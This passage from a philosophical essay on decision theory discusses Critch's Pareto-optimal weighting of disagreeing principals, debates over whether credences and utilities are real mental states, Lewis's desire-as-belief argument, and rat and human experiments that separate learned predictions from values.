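Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people, companies or countries that build a machine to act for both of them. They have different beliefs and utilities and want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one without being worse for the other. Each judges policies by their own credences. They know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own in response, so the problem with the urn doesn't arise.

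In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Before deciding, the robot looks at the cake through a sensor. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red and a 10 per cent chance of looking green, and Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

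A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weight after looking at the cake would always halve it, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must instead multiply each person's weight by how probable that person thought the robot's observations were. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, and halving it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. The weights change in the same way as credences under Bayes' rule, although they measure how much the robot should count each person's utilities. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their relative weights would never change and Harsanyi's rule would apply.

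Whether anyone's weight changes also depends on the description. Suppose we redescribe both people as having a credence of 1/2 in red. A whole cake is then worth 54 to Alice if it looks red and 6 if it looks green, and these values are reversed for Bob. Half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one. When the cake looks red, giving it all to Alice scores 54 and halving it scores 36 + 4 = 40. The robot follows the same policy as before, but Alice's and Bob's weights stay equal, and we would say it gave Alice the cake because she cared more about cake that looked red.

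If Alice and Bob had equal weights, Gilboa and colleagues' rule would have the group halve the cake instead, because with an averaged credence of 1/2 the bet on colour gives each of them an expected 15. The rule stops them from taking a gamble that is attractive only because they disagree, but it gives them a policy that both consider worse than the bet.

Critch doesn't claim that Pareto optimality makes an agreement fair, since a policy that served only Alice could also be Pareto optimal. A policy that begins with equal weights can also become very one-sided. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, and Alice and Bob each keep their original beliefs about every new cake. After three red cakes in a row, Alice's weight is 9^3 = 729 times Bob's, and she would get the fourth cake even if it looked green. Bob could accept this policy at the start because he thought the chance of three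 red cakes in a row was only 1 in 1,000.

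## What could separate belief from desire apart from choice

Ruth's and Colin's choices can't show whether they disagree about the railway or need the wager as insurance. If there is a fact of the matter, we need some other kind of evidence to establish it.

### Summaries of preferences or causes of them

According to Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), the orthodox reading of Savage and Jeffrey takes preferences as basic and treats probabilities and utilities as mathematical constructs built from them. On this constructivist view, equivalent probability-utility pairs describe the same agent. Realists take credences and utilities to be mental states that cause preferences, and think at most one pair is correct.

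Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that a representation can fit an agent without being true of it, just as we can represent a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk. Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out maximising expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain act would put Irene Adler in danger, and wants her to be in danger, yet still prefers to keep her safe. A representation theorem would wrongly assign him the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

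A constructivist can reply that the story makes no sense, because if Holmes still does everything he can to protect Adler, nothing makes it true that he wants her in danger. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the constructivist is assuming a tight link between preferences and states of mind, and they ask whether that link is supposed to hold as a matter of fact or by definition.

If it is a factual claim, it conflicts with what psychologists have found. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. This is hard to explain as maximising expected utility, and other theories predict such choices better. A constructivist could claim only that the link would hold for people whose preferences met all the axioms. But we have never met such people, and some of them might be like the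 downhearted husband, for whom the theorem still gave the wrong credences even though he satisfied Savage's axioms.

If the link is a definition, anyone who has credences and utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so advising them to do so is pointless. People who violate the axioms would have no credences or utilities.

The constructivist's best response is probably to give up talking about states of mind. Decision theory would then only require people to have coherent preferences. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the representation theorem adds nothing to this requirement, because it assumes the axioms of coherence. An economist who only wants to predict choices may not mind giving up talk of states of mind, but a constructivist has to tell Mrs Smith that her husband's bets are the only answer to her question about what he believes.

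Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, also point out that beliefs are connected to fear, anger and other states of mind, not only to choices. These connections could help to distinguish the devastated husband, who thinks his wife's chances are even, from a man who is certain she will live. Surprise seems a more useful test than fear, because how afraid a man is depends on how bad her death would be as well as on how likely he thinks it is. If she died, the man who had been certain would be astonished, whereas the devastated husband would grieve without being very surprised. But we have no agreed way to convert a degree of surprise into a credence.

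### Different numbers for the same belief

A realist also has to decide which features of a credence function are real. In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda described a rival to probability in which we multiply each credence by 9 and add 1. The walker's 0.6 for rain becomes 6.4, and her 0.4 for dry weather becomes 4.6. These numbers break the rules of probability, because they add up to 11 while a certainty gets 10. But suppose she subtracts 1 from each number before multiplying it by a utility. The two acts then score:

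Taking the umbrella: 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45

Leaving it at home: 5.4 × 0 + 3.6 × 10 = 36

She still takes the umbrella. Her preferences fit Zynda's numbers and his rule just as well, so they can't show that her degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda concluded that only the features shared by all such representations are real. On this view, the walker really thinks rain is more likely than dry weather, but the size of the difference comes from our choice of scale. Beliefs can still be incoherent. For example, if C is incompatible with both A and B, it is incoherent to think that A is more likely than B but that "A or C" is not more likely than "B or C".

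Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then no longer say that the walker thinks rain is much more likely than a late bus, or that Ruth is more confident than Colin that the line will open. They add that the size of a difference in credence affects how people deliberate. Someone who must stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien will choose at once, but would need a little longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being an alien.

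Zynda's view may recover more than this objection allows. If the walker compares enough propositions, "twice as likely as a late bus" can mean "as likely as one or other of two incompatible events, each as likely as a late bus". Savage's coin tosses measured her credence in rain using only such comparisons. If Ruth and Colin both think all the sequences of tosses are equally likely, they could each compare the railway with the same tosses, and we could then compare their confidence.

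*Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft paper that extends Zynda's example, looks for a general account of when two different representations describe the same thing. Realists need such an account because, without one, it is unclear what they mean when they say that someone has a credence of 0.6.

Zynda's numbers look like a harmless change of notation, since they keep all propositions in the same order of likelihood. Statewise rescaling can change that order. For example, it can lower the walker's credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.4, which makes dry weather more likely than rain. The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation can also change the order, by making one of two equally likely propositions more likely than the other. Anyone who thinks the order of likelihood is a real feature of the agent's mind must therefore reject one of the two descriptions in each of the last two cases,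 even if the exact numbers are conventional.

### Taking credence as basic

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued against defining credences in terms of preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences. He may still think that rain is likely, but if credences were defined in terms of preferences, he could not have any credences. Eriksson and Hájek suggested that credence may be a basic notion, which we can use and understand without defining it in other terms.

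The argument assumes that a monk could have beliefs but no desires. A constructivist may doubt this, since a monk who eats when he is hungry and steps around puddles seems to prefer some things to others. But he might do these things out of habit, and it would be odd if he lost all his opinions about the weather when he lost his last desire.

A harder question for this view is what makes a credence one half instead of three quarters. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that nobody has numbers in their head, so even if a belief is a real inner state that causes behaviour, some non-numerical fact about the agent must explain why one number describes it better than another. For the monk, comparisons of likelihood could be part of the explanation. The lecture notes suggest that it is natural to look at choices too, at least for desires. If someone gets out of bed out of a sense of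 duty, it is hard to understand the claim that his desire to stay in bed was stronger without further explanation.

Easwaran also starts from credences and utilities, and uses them to work out what an agent should prefer. On the orthodox view, if an agent's preferences don't match the expected utilities we calculate, we have assigned her the wrong credences or utilities, and she has made no mistake. Easwaran wants the theory to be able to criticise her preferences. He notes that many philosophers think the basic rules for belief come from the aim of believing what is true, not from the use of beliefs in guiding action.

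His method begins with cases where one act is plainly better, and extends these by finding acts between which the agent should be indifferent. A ticket that gives 11 units of utility if a coin lands tails is better than one that gives 10 on tails, if both give nothing on heads. If the agent's credences in heads and tails are equal, she should be indifferent between 10 on tails and 10 on heads. She should therefore prefer 11 on tails to 10 on heads, although the latter would give her more if the coin landed heads. Easwaran checks at each stage that no later step will reverse an earlier preference, so he can prove that the preferences are consistent instead of assuming that they are.

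This shows that decision theory doesn't have to treat preferences as basic. But the approach takes the agent's credences and utilities as given, and it implies that Ruth should have the same preferences whether we start from her original pair or the rewritten one, so a constructivist can still ask what makes one of these pairs hers.

Robert Nau, a decision theorist, thinks that only the agent's word could separate belief from desire apart from choice. Baccelli quotes his claim that "true probability" makes sense only as a primitive that people reveal in "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Nau was not endorsing such reports. He thinks that statistics and decision analysis can do without pure measures of belief and use the rates at which people will bet money. Like prices in financial markets, these rates mix belief with the value of money.

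"Unsubstantiated" may be too harsh. Mrs Smith can check her husband's figures against what happened to his other patients, as the public can check a forecaster's. A match is also some evidence that he believes what he says, since it would otherwise be a coincidence. But his answer, like a forecaster's, can depend on what he wants. He might give his wife a higher figure than he gives other patients because he can't bear to frighten her. He may also not know his credence precisely enough to tell 0.5 from 0.55.

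### What evidence should change

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their functions. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas someone with a desire wants the world to fit the desire. If the walker believes it is raining and then sees a dry street, she should give up the belief, but if she only wants it to rain, the dry street gives her no reason to stop wanting it.

Behaviour can sometimes reveal this difference. Suppose April raised her credence in alignment research to 10 per cent because of a survey of experts, and then learns that somebody invented the answers. She should go back to her earlier credence and return to the malaria charity. Autumn never relied on the survey, so she has no reason to change her grants.

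The news distinguishes April from Autumn because they reached their decisions for different reasons. It would not distinguish April from a fully rescaled version of herself, who would condition on the same news and also go back to the malaria charity. In each description, the news changes her credences but not her utilities. The difference in function therefore helps us tell which of her changes are changes of belief, but not what her initial credences were.

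### Whether a desire could be a belief about what is good

Moral arguments changed Autumn's values, which suggests that she may have changed her mind about what is good. If every desire were a belief about what is good, trading credence for utility would only mean trading one belief for another. The philosopher David Lewis argued against this view of desire in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and, more simply, in *Desire as Belief II* (1996).

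Suppose that how much an agent desires something always equals her credence that it would be good, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Consider a woman who doesn't know whether she will give to a charity, or whether giving would be good. Her credence in each is one half, and she thinks the two are independent, so the desirability of giving is also one half. An informant who knows both facts then tells her only that she will give, or giving would be good, or both.

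| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| She gives, and giving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She gives, and giving would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't give, and giving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't give, and giving would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that giving would be good has risen to 2/3, but the desirability of giving, in Jeffrey's sense, is still 1/2. That desirability is an average over the worlds where she gives, and the informant has not ruled out any of those worlds or changed their relative weights. So her desire to give no longer equals her credence that giving would be good.

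The argument assumes that she updates by conditioning and that evidence doesn't change how desirable each complete world is. Supposing that she gives doesn't change how desirable giving is. If desire always equals belief, her credence that giving would be good must therefore be the same whether or not she supposes that she gives. Except in trivial cases, some possible evidence will make these two credences differ.

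Huw Price replied in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989) that we should use Autumn's credence, on the supposition that she gives, that giving would be good. In the example, this credence is one half both before and after she hears from the informant, so it matches the desirability of giving both times. Lewis's argument doesn't refute this version, but it replaces utilities with her conditional beliefs about goodness. We still couldn't tell from her grants alone how much of her choice came from these beliefs and how much from her belief about whether the research will succeed.

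### Changing one factor at a time

Psychologists have looked for a division between belief and desire by changing what an animal wants without changing what it has learned about the world. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment of this kind, now known as outcome devaluation. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then took the rats away from the lever and made some ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. This put each group off the food it had eaten before becoming ill.

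Adams and Dickinson then let the rats press the lever again, but without delivering any food. The rats put off the lever's food pressed less than those put off the free food. They got no pellets, so they could not have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they had learned earlier about the lever with their new dislike of the food. If a rat had stored only a general tendency to press, or a single figure for how good pressing was, the illness should have made no difference until the rat pressed and tasted the food again.

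Contingency degradation changes the other factor. Experimenters keep the food as attractive as before but also deliver it when the animal has not pressed. If a press brings food with a chance of 0.2 and waiting never does, pressing adds 0.2 to the chance of food. Once waiting also brings food with a chance of 0.2, pressing adds nothing, and rats press less. In versions with two actions that earn different foods, giving the rats one of the foods for free mainly reduces the action that earns it, which suggests that they are not just less hungry or too busy eating.

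In 1998, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson described preliminary studies of rats with brain damage. One part of the frontal cortex seemed to matter for learning how actions lead to food, and the insular cortex for learning how much a food is worth. This is better evidence of separate storage than the behaviour of healthy rats, because damage to one place would probably disturb both kinds of learning if the brain stored only the product of the two. However, Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing a lever for food even after he had put them off it. So the same animal may sometimes combine a prediction with a value and sometimes act out of habit, without using either.

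### Changed rewards and changed routes

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared how people respond to the two kinds of change. Participants learned two chains of positions, 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6. For illustration, suppose position 5 gives a reward of 10 and position 6 a reward of 1, so starting at 1 is better.

The participants then practised from positions 3 and 4 only. In one condition, the experimenters swapped the two rewards. In another, they swapped the routes instead, so that 3 now led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Either change made it better to start at 2, but the participants had not been back to the starting positions since the change. Finally, the experimenters asked them where they would rather start.

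A participant's answers should depend on what she has stored. She might store every link and reward separately and work out each chain each time. She might store where each start eventually leads, together with the rewards, which is the "successor representation" of the title. Or she might store only a total value for each start. The table shows the values she would give to starting at 1 and at 2.

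| What she stores | After the rewards change | After the routes change |
|---|---|---|
| Each link and each reward | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |
| Where each start leads, and each reward | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| A total value for each start | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |

In two experiments, participants adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. They should have adjusted to neither if they had stored only total values, and equally well to both if they had recalculated every chain. The result fits the successor representation best, but participants also adjusted somewhat to changed routes, so they probably combined methods.

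The finding supports the realist's claim that people store values separately from predictions. But it also makes it harder to assign a person a single credence function. A participant may know that 1 leads to 3, and have just learned that 3 leads to 6, yet still choose as if 1 led to 5. We would assign her opposite credences depending on whether we used the separate links or the outdated prediction. Meacham and Weisberg's warning applies here, because a probability function and a utility function that together fit her choices may describe neither what she knows about the links nor how she reached her decision.

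None of these experiments measures the size of either factor. Suppose a rat acts as if a press has a 0.2 chance of bringing food worth 10, and waiting brings nothing. The press is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. It would also be worth 2 to a rat that thought the chance was 0.4 and valued the food at 5. If illness removes four fifths of the food's value, the press's value falls to 0.4 for both rats. If the experimenters instead halve the chance that a press brings food, and each rat halves its estimate, the press's value falls to 1 for both. Each experiment multiplies one factor and the product by the same number, whatever the factor's original size. To find the factors themselves, a researcher would need a further assumption, such as that a well-trained rat's estimate matches how often its presses brought food.
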